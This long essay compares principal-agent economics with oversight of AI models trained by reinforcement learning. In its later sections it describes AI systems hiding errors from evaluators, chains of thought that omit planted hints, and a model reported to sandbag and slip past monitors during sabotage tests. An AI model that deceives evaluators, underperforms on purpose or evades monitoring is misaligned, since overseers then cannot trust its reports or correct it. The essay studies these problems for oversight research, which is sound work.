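# Hidden Effort in Economics and Recorded but Unjudged Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning

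## Seeing what an agent did and judging whether it was right

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, wants something done and another party, the agent, does it. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture in economics, gives the examples of an employee working for a manager, a lawyer serving a client, a doctor treating a patient and a chief executive serving a board. The agent bears the burden of the work while the principal enjoys the result, so the two may want different things, and economists have studied how the principal should pay the agent since about 1970. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error from numerical rewards. The program's designer faces a similar question of what to reward to get the behaviour they want.

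In the standard economic model, the principal cannot see what the agent does. In reinforcement learning, a computer usually records every step the agent takes, but often nobody can say whether those steps were good.

### The hidden-action model

Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) set out the version of the model that later courses and surveys build on. The agent picks an action a, which costs him c(a). The result x, usually a sum of money, depends on the action and on luck, so each action has a probability distribution over results, f(x|a). The principal sees x but not a, so her pay rule, w(x), can depend only on x. The agent takes whichever action gives him the highest expected value of u(w(x)) − c(a), where u measures how much he values money, and he refuses the job if he can do better elsewhere. Economists call the resulting conflict moral hazard, or hidden action. They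 often call a "effort", though it can stand for any choice by the agent that the principal can't see.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The agent has three actions, and the result is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Average result |
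|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 |

Both parties care only about averages here, and the principal cannot charge the agent for a bad result. Action 3 creates the most value after costs, 6 − 2 = 4. Her best contract pays 3 when the result is worth 7 and nothing otherwise. Under action 3 the agent then expects 2.5 in pay and clears 0.5 after his costs. Action 2 would also leave him 0.5, and by the usual convention he breaks the tie in her favour. She keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. If she could see the action, she could promise 2 for action 3 and nothing for anything else, and keep the whole 4. Holmström's term for an arrangement of this kind, which penalises every action but the right one, is a forcing contract. Hidden action costs her 0.5. (In Holmström's own version the agent dislikes risk, and the loss comes from pay that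 swings with luck.)

The forcing contract works only because the principal already has the table. Holmström explains in his lecture that the principal and agent share the same beliefs about the distributions, so the principal can predict what the agent will do under any pay rule without watching him. In the solved model she even knows which action he took, but she cannot base his pay on it because she has not observed it. Dütting and colleagues count this reliance on perfect knowledge of probabilities and costs among the drawbacks of optimal contracts, which are also sensitive to small changes in those numbers.

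The textbook model assumes that the principal cannot see a, and that she knows f(x|a), which she uses to work out which a she wants. Suppose instead that she can see the action but doesn't know f(x|a). A forcing contract has to name an action, and she has no basis for choosing one. If she guesses and orders action 2, paying its cost of 1, she keeps 4 − 1 = 3. That is less than the 3.5 she could earn by knowing f(x|a) without seeing the action. She might work out f(x|a) by watching many rounds, but she would then be learning from the results which action was good.

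Economists have also relaxed the assumption about what the principal knows. Dütting and colleagues describe work by Gabriel Carroll in which the principal knows only some of the actions open to the agent and wants the highest payoff she can guarantee whatever else he might do. She gets this by paying him a fixed share of the result. In the example above, a share contract earns her at most 3, but she needs to value only the result, not the action.

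### Trajectories and rewards

In reinforcement learning the agent is a policy, a rule (now usually a neural network) that takes in the current state and returns an action. One run produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions. The designer supplies a reward function R(τ), and training adjusts the policy to raise its average reward. The reward is a number that guides this adjustment, not a wage, and the agent has no job to refuse. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) applies this scheme to a language model that writes out solutions. Each line of reasoning is an action, and the state is the text so far.

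Since the computer stores τ, R could in principle depend on all of it, but R often depends on very little of it. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a common arrangement for mathematics in which the model writes its reasoning, then puts a final answer in a marked box. A program returns 1 if that answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, so the reasoning is recorded but does not affect the reward.

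An outcome reward depends only on the result. The pay rule w(x) is an example, which economists call output-based pay. A method reward depends on the steps taken. Economists call this input-based pay, and machine-learning papers call it process supervision. A forcing contract is a method reward, and so is a mark for each line of a proof. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses the difference in symbols. Over T steps, an outcome reward is zero at every step t < T and gives a score only at t = T. A method reward scores each step, usually with a process reward model, a second model trained to score steps.

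Scoring each step shows where a solution went wrong, which a single score at the end cannot do. But most reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks relies on outcome rewards alone, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026). One reason is that intermediate steps can be hard to check automatically. Uesato and colleagues had no reliable program for deciding whether a step was correct, so they had to ask people. Designers often reward outcomes even though they have a record of the agent's method, unlike the principal in economics, who pays for outcomes because she cannot see the method.

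### Observable and evaluable

What an agent did is *observable* if the principal has a record of it, and *evaluable* if she could tell from such a record whether it was good. Even when she has no record, we can ask what she would conclude if she were given one.

In markets such as car repair, a buyer can see what the seller did without being able to judge whether it was right. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, survey credence goods, which are goods and services for which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. A stranger in a city can watch every turn of a taxi ride and still not know whether the driver took the shortest route. A car owner can ask the mechanic to leave the old part in the boot, which proves that he replaced it, and still not know whether it needed replacing.

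The reverse also happens. Dulleck et al. note in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that the term is also used for goods whose buyers know what they want but cannot observe what they get, such as dolphin-safe tuna. A customer of an AI company can be in the same position, since the full record of an agent's work belongs to whoever runs the computer. According to *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), the principal usually does not see her AI agents' reasoning traces, and the explanations she receives typically come after the fact.

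| | Evaluable | Not evaluable |
|---|---|---|
| **Observable** | *Everyday:* a client watches a decorator paint the wall in the colour she chose. *Machine learning:* a formal proof, every step of which a proof-checking program can test. | *Everyday:* a taxi ride through a strange city. *Machine learning:* a stored chain of thought (the reasoning a language model writes before it answers) whose steps neither a program nor the overseer can judge. |
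| **Not observable** | *Everyday:* whether a fishing boat spared the dolphins. *Machine learning:* whether a hired AI agent opened files that the customer had placed off limits, when she has no access to its log. | *Everyday:* a surgeon's choices while the patient is under anaesthetic. *Machine learning:* the withheld reasoning of another company's AI agent on a problem beyond the customer's expertise. |

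The textbook principal is in the lower left cell, and the designer of a reasoning model is often in the upper right. But a case can change cells when the principal changes. A patient with medical training may be able to judge a treatment that another patient has to take on trust, and there is some evidence that this matters. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ from other people in health and in willingness to have surgery, so the figure is suggestive at best.

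Evaluability is also a matter of degree. Uesato and colleagues asked people to check solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems. For one model trained on final answers, raters on average found a faulty step in 19.8% of the solutions that had reached the right answer. The share was 7.9% if both raters had to agree on the fault and 31.7% if one was enough. The models are old now, but the spread comes from disagreement between the human raters, who had the whole record and a reference solution.

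Observing more of what an agent does can also change the problem without removing it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer imagine a garage whose customer cannot see the repair and pays only if the car runs afterwards. A dishonest garage will do the small job and bill for the large one, because doing the large job would raise its costs without raising the bill. If the customer can inspect the replaced parts but still cannot tell what the car needed, the garage can no longer bill for work it did not do, so it does unnecessary work whenever that is more profitable.

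### Three meanings of "verifiable"

All three literatures use the word "verifiable", and each uses it differently.

In contract theory, "verifiable" means provable to a court. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, calls a variable verifiable when the parties can write enforceable contracts on it. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant that buys coal from the mine next door. The plant's owner may know what the coal costs to dig, but if that cost is "merely observable" to the two parties, a contract cannot simply tie the price to it. The principal here can see and judge the cost but lacks proof that would convince an outsider. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, accordingly lists non-verifiability separately from hidden action.

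For credence goods, verifiability means that the buyer can see, and prove, which service the seller supplied. Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish this from *liability*, a rule that protects the buyer from a treatment too cheap to solve the problem. A buyer can verify that a car's engine was replaced even if the car never needed a new one.

In reinforcement learning, "verifiable" describes answers that a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, introduced the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that gives a fixed reward if a deterministic check finds the answer correct and nothing otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists sources of such checks, including unit tests for code, proof checkers for logic, and wins or losses in games. It also warns that a solution can pass the check without being correct,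 for instance by exploiting weak tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that even a sound check usually captures only a narrow notion of quality. Except in formal proofs, where the checker goes through every line, a verifiable reward reveals little about the method, because a correct final answer earns full reward even if the reasoning behind it is nonsense.

### Where the limit might lie

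A principal may fail to get what she wants because she sees too little of what the agent does. She could recognise good work if she saw it, so the remedy is to let her see more of the agent's work through supervision, audits or logs. Holmström's theorem addresses this problem by showing that any further information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can improve the contract.

Her problem may instead be evaluation. She has the record, or could get it, but cannot tell whether what the agent did was right. More logs would not resolve this. A better judge would help, as would a way to trace results back to the steps that produced them.

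Somebody may also be able to judge the work, but only at too high a cost, or with no way to give the judgement any effect. Uesato and colleagues used a single set of problems because recruiting people able to assess reasoning had a large up-front cost. They obtained human labels on 1,560 solutions. When their training method sampled whole solutions, it drew 96 for each of the 7,118 training problems, or roughly 683,000 in a single round, which was too many for any team of annotators to read.

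Enforcement is hardly an issue inside a training run, where the designer sets the reward and the algorithm applies it, but it becomes one when a customer pays for an AI's work. Dütting and colleagues observe that AI companies now mostly charge by subscription or by the token (a fragment of text that language models read or write). They consider paying an AI marketing agent according to the profit or audience engagement it generates instead. The buyer and seller would then have to agree on a measure of success that a court could check as well as they can.

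## The case that observation is the bottleneck

A principal who knows exactly which action she wants can still lose money because she cannot observe whether the agent takes it. The economic theory of hidden action shows when observing more would help her, and some research suggests that overseers of language models also observe too little.

### What hidden effort costs

In Holmström's 1979 model, the principal looks for the best pay rule w(x) for bringing about an action a, under two conditions: the agent, who dislikes risk, must be willing to take the job, and a must be the action that suits him best. If the principal cares only about averages, her best pay rule satisfies

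1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ · f_a(x|a) / f(x|a)

except where one party's wealth limits the payment. Here u′ is the value to the agent of a little more money. It falls as his pay rises, so a larger right-hand side means higher pay. The term f_a is the rate at which the probability of x changes when he works slightly harder, and λ and μ are constants that make the two conditions hold.

If the principal could see the agent's effort a, she could drop the last term and pay him the same whatever the result, so he would bear no risk. Holmström proved that μ is positive when she can't see a. Pay then rises after results that more effort makes more likely and falls after results that it makes less likely. The ratio f_a/f measures how strongly a result counts as evidence about effort.

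A small example shows what this costs. Suppose an agent can either work, which lowers his utility by 1, or slack, which doesn't. His utility from a wage w is u(w) = √w, and he could get a utility of 1 elsewhere. The principal gains 20 from a success and nothing from a failure. The agent succeeds with probability 3/4 if he works and 1/4 if he slacks.

If she can see his effort, she pays him 4 for working, which leaves him with √4 − 1 = 1. If she can't, a flat payment of 4 would lead him to slack. The effort of working lowers his utility by 1 and raises his chance of success by 1/2, so a success has to be worth 2 more to him than a failure. The cheapest way to do this is to pay 6.25 for a success and 0.25 for a failure, which he values at 2.5 and 0.5. The average payment rises to 4.75, but he is no better off, because the extra 0.75 only makes up for the risk. A perfect monitor would save her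 that 0.75, so that is the most she should pay for one.

With two effort levels, the ratio in the pay rule becomes 1 − f(x|slack)/f(x|work), which is 2/3 for a success and −2 for a failure. Failure is the stronger evidence, so it moves his utility three times as far from the flat level of 2.

Now add a supervisor who reports whether the agent worked and is right three times out of four, whatever the result.

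| What the principal sees | Payments | Average payment | What she keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's effort | 4 for working | 4 | 11 |
| The result only | 6.25 for success, 0.25 for failure | 4.75 | 10.25 |
| The result and the supervisor's report | 4.84 if both are good, 4 if they conflict, 0.04 if both are bad | 4.225 | 10.775 |

A supervisor who is wrong a quarter of the time still recovers 70% of the loss.

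Holmström proved a general version of this, which economists call the informativeness principle. An additional signal y can make both parties better off exactly when it carries information about the agent's action that x does not. The signal is worthless if f(x,y|a) = g(x,y) · h(x,a), which means that once the principal knows x, the probability of y does not depend on the agent's action. A second supervisor who only looked up the results would therefore add nothing. A useful signal can be very noisy, and it can be about something other than the agent's behaviour. In Holmström's example, a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running should earn more if the part that failed was outside his control.

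The principal can also investigate only after bad results, or at random, rather than monitor all the time. If she can impose heavy penalties, even a small chance of an exact check is enough to keep the agent working.

Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, note that economists regard the informativeness principle as perhaps the most robust result in the field, but show that it needs a qualification. Holmström's proof considers only small departures from the action the principal wants, and the agent may be tempted by a large one. A record of office hours shows whether a manager is shirking, but it is useless if he is tempted to come in every day and spend the firm's money on a hopeless project that interests him. The signal has to distinguish the wanted action from every alternative. If it does, it has value in all but knife-edge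 cases.

The principle also doesn't show how much a signal is worth or account for the cost of getting one. The evidence from real contracts is mixed. Holmström saw support for the theory in contracts with detailed provisions for strikes, accidents and natural disasters. But in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom noted that employment contracts very often specify fixed wages, which they called a puzzle for the theory.

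### Agents who do not mind risk

The whole loss of 0.75 in the example came from the agent's dislike of risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) proved in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* that monitoring the agent's action gains nothing if he is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about his average pay. Their proof takes any contract, including one that depends on the action, and replaces it with one under which the agent keeps the entire result and pays the principal a fixed sum equal to what she received on average before. The principal is therefore no worse off. Neither is the agent, since he can still choose his old action and get the same average pay. Because he now keeps everything that extra effort produces, he does best by choosing the action that creates the most value.

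In Dütting and colleagues' example with three actions, the principal could let the agent keep the result in return for a fixed payment of 4. The agent would average 6 − 4 − 2 = 0 under action 3 and do worse under any other action. The principal would get 4, as much as she could have had by watching him.

The economic argument is hard to carry over to reinforcement learning because training normally aims at average reward, so a reward that is equally likely to be 10 or −10 counts the same as a steady 0. If the designer can measure the result x accurately, she can set the reward equal to x, and the policy that earns the most reward is also the one she wants. Watching the steps might help training find that policy sooner, but Holmström's theorem does not cover how a policy is learned.

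One reply is that agents often have limited liability, meaning nobody can make them pay more than they have. Under action 3 the result is 1 one time in six, and the agent would then owe the principal 3 more than he had taken in. If she cannot collect it, the fixed-payment contract fails and she again earns the 3.5 from her best contract. Limited liability is why hidden action cost her 0.5 even though both parties cared only about averages. This reply may apply to a small company that sells the work of AI agents and could go bankrupt. It does not apply inside a training run, where a reward of −1,000 does not require anyone to have 1,000.

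Poor measures of output are a better reason to think observation matters in training. Harris and Raviv assume that both parties always observe the output, x. A designer who sees only an estimate of x and rewards that estimate will get a policy that maximises it. Any gap between the estimate and x then matters, even if the agent is indifferent to risk.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

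Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a policy on people's judgements about which of two trajectories is better. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses the case where the policy has access to the full state of the environment but the human evaluator sees only some observations. In the paper's model, she forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers the trajectory with the higher average value under that belief. Standard training then rewards the policy for how good its trajectories look to her.

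The main example is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. If the log is silent, the evaluator does not know whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose the installation works half the time, and a success is worth 6. A failure with a visible error is worth −4, a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to repair, and not trying is worth 0. If the evaluator thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a silent log means a hidden failure, she values a silent log at −1.5.

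An agent that leaves errors visible is worth (6 − 4)/2 = 1 on average, and the evaluator sees it as worth that much. An agent that hides them is worth (6 − 6)/2 = 0 but appears to be worth (6 − 1.5)/2 = 2.25, so training favours hiding. This changes only if the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above two in three.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy looks better than a truly optimal one because the evaluator overrates it more. In the opposite problem, which they call overjustification, the policy gives up real value to keep the evaluator from underrating it, for example by producing long logs that she would rather not read. They proved that if observations are deterministic and training on the feedback produces a policy that isn't truly optimal, that policy must show at least one of these problems compared with an optimal policy.

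A designer who knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly could try to correct for what the evaluator cannot see, by working backwards from the judgements to the values behind them. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simple simulated settings. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, once by luck. The correction can fail because the evaluator cannot observe some differences at all. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so no amount of feedback can show how the two cases differ in value.

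The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about the environment. She could then give correct feedback without observing anything, as Holmström's principal can work out what the agent does without watching him. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

Lang and colleagues' results support the observation view without assuming risk aversion. Still, the evaluator's ignorance is partly the designer's choice. The failed installation left traces on the computer, and the designer could have shown them to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues also expect evaluators to see less as tasks grow, but they attribute this partly to the time people would need to check everything.

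### A transcript is not the whole action

An evaluator with the complete transcript may still not observe all of a language model's action, because the text does not show the numerical operations that produce each word. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer.

Researchers often plant a hint in a question to test whether a model's chain of thought discloses what influenced its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), whose results Young (2026) summarises in *Lie to Me*, added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which the hint had influenced the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their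 chains of thought mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from a stolen answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model gave a different answer without it and the suggested answer with it, which happened 10,276 times. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 79.4% for the stolen answer key and 35.5% for the earlier conversation.

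DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, nearly double the earlier figure. To explain the increase, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The score depends heavily on the judge. On the same transcripts, a single language model found acknowledgements in 69.7% of all cases, while keyword matching combined with a panel of three other models found them in 82.6%. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%.

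Young's most direct evidence for the observation view comes from comparing the models' reasoning with their final answers. A rough keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. A customer who sees only the answer misses most of these mentions.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, and justifies the two answers with incompatible reasoning. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

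An overseer may not need complete faithfulness. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a chain of thought can be useful evidence even if it does not explain how the model reached its answer. Oversight depends instead on *monitorability*, which is whether someone reading the chain of thought can tell that the model is misbehaving. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides this into coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed) and legibility (whether a person can follow it). Poor coverage is a failure of observation, while poor legibility is closer to a failure of evaluation, because the overseer has the text but can't make sense of it.

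Monitorability can get worse as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card's description of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

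OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. It also found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and it considers Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if those flags came from a monitor that relies on the chain of thought, a less revealing chain of thought would also reduce the number of flags.

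Some researchers suspect the design of the network is partly responsible. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes its internal values through the same layers several times before producing each word. This lets a model do more of its reasoning outside the text. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. The evidence so far is mixed. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, ran small open models with more loops than usual. Monitorability fell on some tasks when they told the models to conceal what had influenced them, but looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth.

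A model can withhold effort without leaving any sign of it in the transcript, which records what the model did but not what it could have done.

### Unseen or unread

The designer can record much more than the text. A network's *activations* are the intermediate numbers it calculates to produce each word, and whoever runs the network can store all of them, including those from every pass through a looped model. The designer can therefore observe a model's unwritten reasoning, although she can't interpret most of it.

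Some evidence suggests that the record contains information the text leaves out. Young cites research that trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's activations to look for information missing from its chain of thought about whether its answer was correct. But we could know that an answer is wrong and still know little about why the model gave it.

Holmström's theorem helps explain why storing more numbers would not be enough. His principal can use a signal y because she knows how its probability depends on the agent's action. A designer with a file of activations has y but doesn't know which patterns go with honest work and which with cheating. The activations may be highly informative in Holmström's sense and still be useless to her until someone learns to interpret them.

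In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) offer a way to distinguish information that is missing from information that the overseer has failed to read. Their monitor reads a prompt X and a chain of thought Z, then predicts a property Y of the model's output, such as whether its code cheats on a test. They prove that reading Z can improve an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 I(Y;Z|X)), where I(Y;Z|X) is the information Z provides about Y beyond what X provides. If this quantity is zero, no monitor can learn anything more about Y by reading the chain of thought.

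If it is positive, a real monitor can still fail. It may not correctly infer what the chain of thought implies about the output, which Anwar and colleagues call an information gap. Or it may fail to recognise cheating even when it correctly predicts the output, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, because these models have little ability to hide reasoning in code. They cite monitors that had the evidence but misjudged it because of misleading justifications.

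According to research that Anwar and colleagues cite, when a model learns to write its reasoning in an encoded form, the best monitor may be a copy of the same model. In that case, the text contained the information, but other readers could not decode it.

Astra's decline looks different because even an ideal reader can learn less from a chain of thought that contains less incriminating information. An overseer who relies on the text therefore sees less than before. The missing information may still be in the activations, but she would need a new method to read them.

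A defender of the observation view could object that a record nobody can read is no better than no record. That may be true for the principal today, but she needs better tools for reading the record, not more data of the same kind.

Customers outside the company that runs the model are still limited by what they can observe, and Young's comparison suggests how much they may be missing. Even the company's records cover only its own systems. If an agent changes something on another organisation's server, the company may have a log of the command but no record of its effect.

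## The case that evaluation is the bottleneck: economic models

A manager can watch an employee all day and still not know whether he is working on the right thing. Economists have also built models in which the principal can see how hard the agent works, and sometimes exactly what he does, but doesn't know which work would be most valuable.

### Paying for effort without knowing the right task

Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, imagines a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes most of the decisions there, checks what the project manager does and pays him a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia, headquarters has little idea what a good manager should be doing, so it leaves most decisions to him and ties his pay to the project's profit. The usual hidden-action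 model predicts the opposite, because profits in Armenia are a less reliable measure of the manager's performance, and tying his pay to them would expose him to more risk for less benefit.

In Prendergast's model the agent can work on one of n tasks. If he puts effort e_i into task i, the output is y_i = p_i + e_i, where p_i is the value of the task apart from his effort. The agent knows every p_i, while the principal knows only their probability distribution. Both care only about their average payoffs. The agent also gets an extra B from his favourite task, but the principal doesn't know which task that is. B is small enough that she would always want him to do the most valuable task. She can observe his effort at a cost of m_e or measure his output at a higher cost of m_y. Prendergast uses m_y to stand for every drawback of paying for output, including any bad behaviour it encourages.

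If the principal observes effort, she can get the efficient amount, e*, by paying the agent exactly enough to compensate him for it. This removes the hidden-action problem. But the pay is the same for every task, so the agent chooses his favourite. The principal could forbid some tasks, but if they all look alike to her, she has no reason to forbid one rather than another.

Suppose there are two tasks, and each p_i comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Under effort pay the agent's favourite task has an average p of 0, so the two parties together get

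e* − C(e*) + B − m_e,

where C(e*) is the cost of his effort. Under outcome pay the agent keeps everything he produces in return for a fixed payment to the principal. He now picks the task with the higher p, and the higher of two such draws averages σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. It is his favourite only half the time, so the two parties get

σ/√π + e* − C(e*) + B/2 − m_y.

Outcome pay is better when the second total is larger than the first, which means

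σ/√π > m_y − m_e + B/2.

Suppose B is small enough to ignore and measuring output costs 2 more than observing effort. Outcome pay is then better when σ is above 2√π, or about 3.5. At σ = 1, the agent's better choice of task adds only 0.56, which is less than the extra cost of 2. At σ = 10, it adds 5.64.

The threshold would still be 3.5 if observing effort were free and measuring output cost 2. The principal would then see everything the agent does at no cost, but she would still do better to pay for results when σ is high, because she has no one to tell her which task is better. When σ is 1, a perfectly reliable adviser would be worth 0.56 to her, because she could order the better task and keep watching effort. When σ is 10, outcome pay already gets the better task done, so the adviser would save her only the 2 it costs to measure output.

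The conflict of interest in this model can be tiny. If B were exactly zero, the agent wouldn't care which task he did and would be willing to choose the better one, even under effort pay. Any positive B makes him ignore p. The principal's loss therefore depends on how much she doesn't know about the tasks, and hardly at all on how far the agent's interests differ from hers.

Harris and Raviv had already shown that a principal gains nothing by watching a risk-neutral agent when both can observe the output. Prendergast assumes that output is costly to measure, so the principal has a reason to watch effort instead. The principal gives up this cheaper option only when she can't judge the effort she would see.

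### More tasks, and asking the agent

Some of Prendergast's extensions change how much the principal loses through her ignorance. The thresholds below use the same cost difference of 2 and again assume that B is too small to matter.

| Case | Outcome pay wins when σ is above |
|---|---|
| Two tasks | 3.5 |
| Two tasks, and in half of all cases the agent's favourite is the more valuable one by design | 7.1 |
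| Three tasks | 2.4 |
| Three tasks, and the principal asks the agent about them | 4.7 |

With three tasks, the best draw averages about 0.85σ, so a free choice is worth more. Prendergast concludes that outcome pay suits complex jobs if there is a good overall measure of performance. Work following Holmström and Milgrom had suggested the opposite, because a complex job has many aspects that nobody measures well, and strong incentives lead the agent to neglect them. Both effects can occur in the same job.

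In the last row, the principal tells the agent to name his favourite task and the one that is best for her, and then picks one of the two at random. If they are the same task, she gets it for certain. The scheme recovers half of what she loses by not knowing the tasks' values. The agent has no reason to lie, since he doesn't care which task he names besides his favourite. But Prendergast notes that if he ranked every task by how much he enjoyed it, she would learn nothing useful by asking.

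Partial knowledge also helps the principal. If some tasks look better than others in advance and uncertainty is low, she can assign the most promising one. When uncertainty is moderate, she may do best to rule out the least promising task, let the agent choose among the rest, and continue to pay for effort. She needs to pay for outcomes only when she knows too little to do either.

### Evidence from farms and franchises

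Prendergast developed the model to explain a puzzle in the data. If risk were the main drawback of outcome pay, such pay should be weaker where results are more uncertain. He collected eleven studies of executives, of which three found this pattern, three found the opposite and five found no relationship. All three studies of sharecroppers, tenant farmers who give the landlord part of the crop, found that farmers kept a larger share when returns were more variable. A franchisee's income depends more on the branch's results than the pay of a manager at a company-owned branch does. Three of five studies of franchising found that companies were more likely to franchise a branch in riskier settings, and the other two found no relationship.

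Rao's study of farmers in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh fits the model particularly well. Tobacco yields were much less certain than rice yields, yet tobacco farmers were more likely to pay a fixed rent and keep whatever they made beyond it. Rao argued that this was because tobacco farmers had more to decide. Land suited to rice is typically unsuitable for other crops, so the area planted with rice barely changed when the price of rice changed. A landlord who knows that a field can only grow rice doesn't need the tenant's judgement about what to plant.

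These patterns have other explanations. Prendergast cites work by Ackerberg and Botticini suggesting that farmers who mind risk less may choose riskier crops, which would produce the same correlation even if landlords knew exactly what their tenants should do. He also acknowledges that researchers rarely observe how much freedom a worker has, although the model depends on it.

The franchising data support the observation view as well. Prendergast lists eight studies that measured how hard a branch was to monitor directly, for example by its distance from headquarters or whether the company had other branches nearby. All eight found more franchising where monitoring was harder. Companies seem to pay for results both when they can't easily watch a branch and when they don't know how someone should run it.

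### When results are easy to distort

Paying for outcomes makes up for the principal's poor judgement of tasks only if she can measure the outcome. Prendergast supposes that a manager at the construction company can doctor the accounts to keep a failing project going. If this is equally easy in both countries, outcome pay becomes less attractive, but the company still has more reason to use it in Armenia than in the other country. But accounts may be easier to doctor in Armenia, where accounting methods are less standard. The company could then do better by paying for effort there, even though it doesn't know what the effort should go into.

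His other example is a surgeon who may avoid risky patients because his pay depends on how many patients die. Colleagues are likely to notice this with a routine operation such as an appendectomy, because they know which patients he ought to accept. They have fewer standards to judge him by in experimental surgery, so he can manipulate his results more easily when his method is harder to judge.

In the formal version, a random factor that only the agent knows makes his effort count for too much or too little in measured output. As this distortion grows, the principal has to weaken the agent's incentives, and more of the value of the agent's effort is lost. Prendergast argues that if the distortion rises quickly enough with uncertainty, the model's main result reverses. With his formula, however, the reversal can hold only over a limited range. The measure still correctly shows which task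 is more valuable, so the principal can lose at most the whole value of effort, while the gain from a better choice of task keeps growing with σ. Doctored accounts are a worse problem than the formula allows for, because they can make the less valuable project look more valuable.

### What a pay formula leaves out

An agent may know more than the principal even when both agree on the task. Raith's *Specific Knowledge and Performance Measurement* (2008) considers an agent who knows better than the principal what his actions will achieve, and whose pay can depend on both inputs and output. Paying the agent for inputs exposes him to less risk, but only paying for output gives him a reason to use what he knows, so the best contract generally does both.

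An example simpler than Raith's model shows how much value can be lost when the principal pays for inputs. Suppose each unit of effort produces output worth either 1 or 3, with equal probability, and the agent knows which before he starts. Effort of e costs him e²/2. If the principal also knew, she would want 1 unit of effort in the first case and 3 in the second. Net of the cost of effort, the output would be worth 0.5 and 4.5, or 2.5 on average.

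Now suppose she can count every unit of effort but doesn't know what a unit produces. Her best formula pays the average, 2 per unit, and the agent supplies 2 units in both cases. That costs him 2 and produces either 2 or 6, so the average gain after costs is 2. The missing 0.5 is half the variance of what a unit of effort produces, and the same rule holds for other numbers. The agent works too hard when effort produces little and not hard enough when it produces a lot. Counting his effort more accurately wouldn't help, because he is already doing what the formula rewards.

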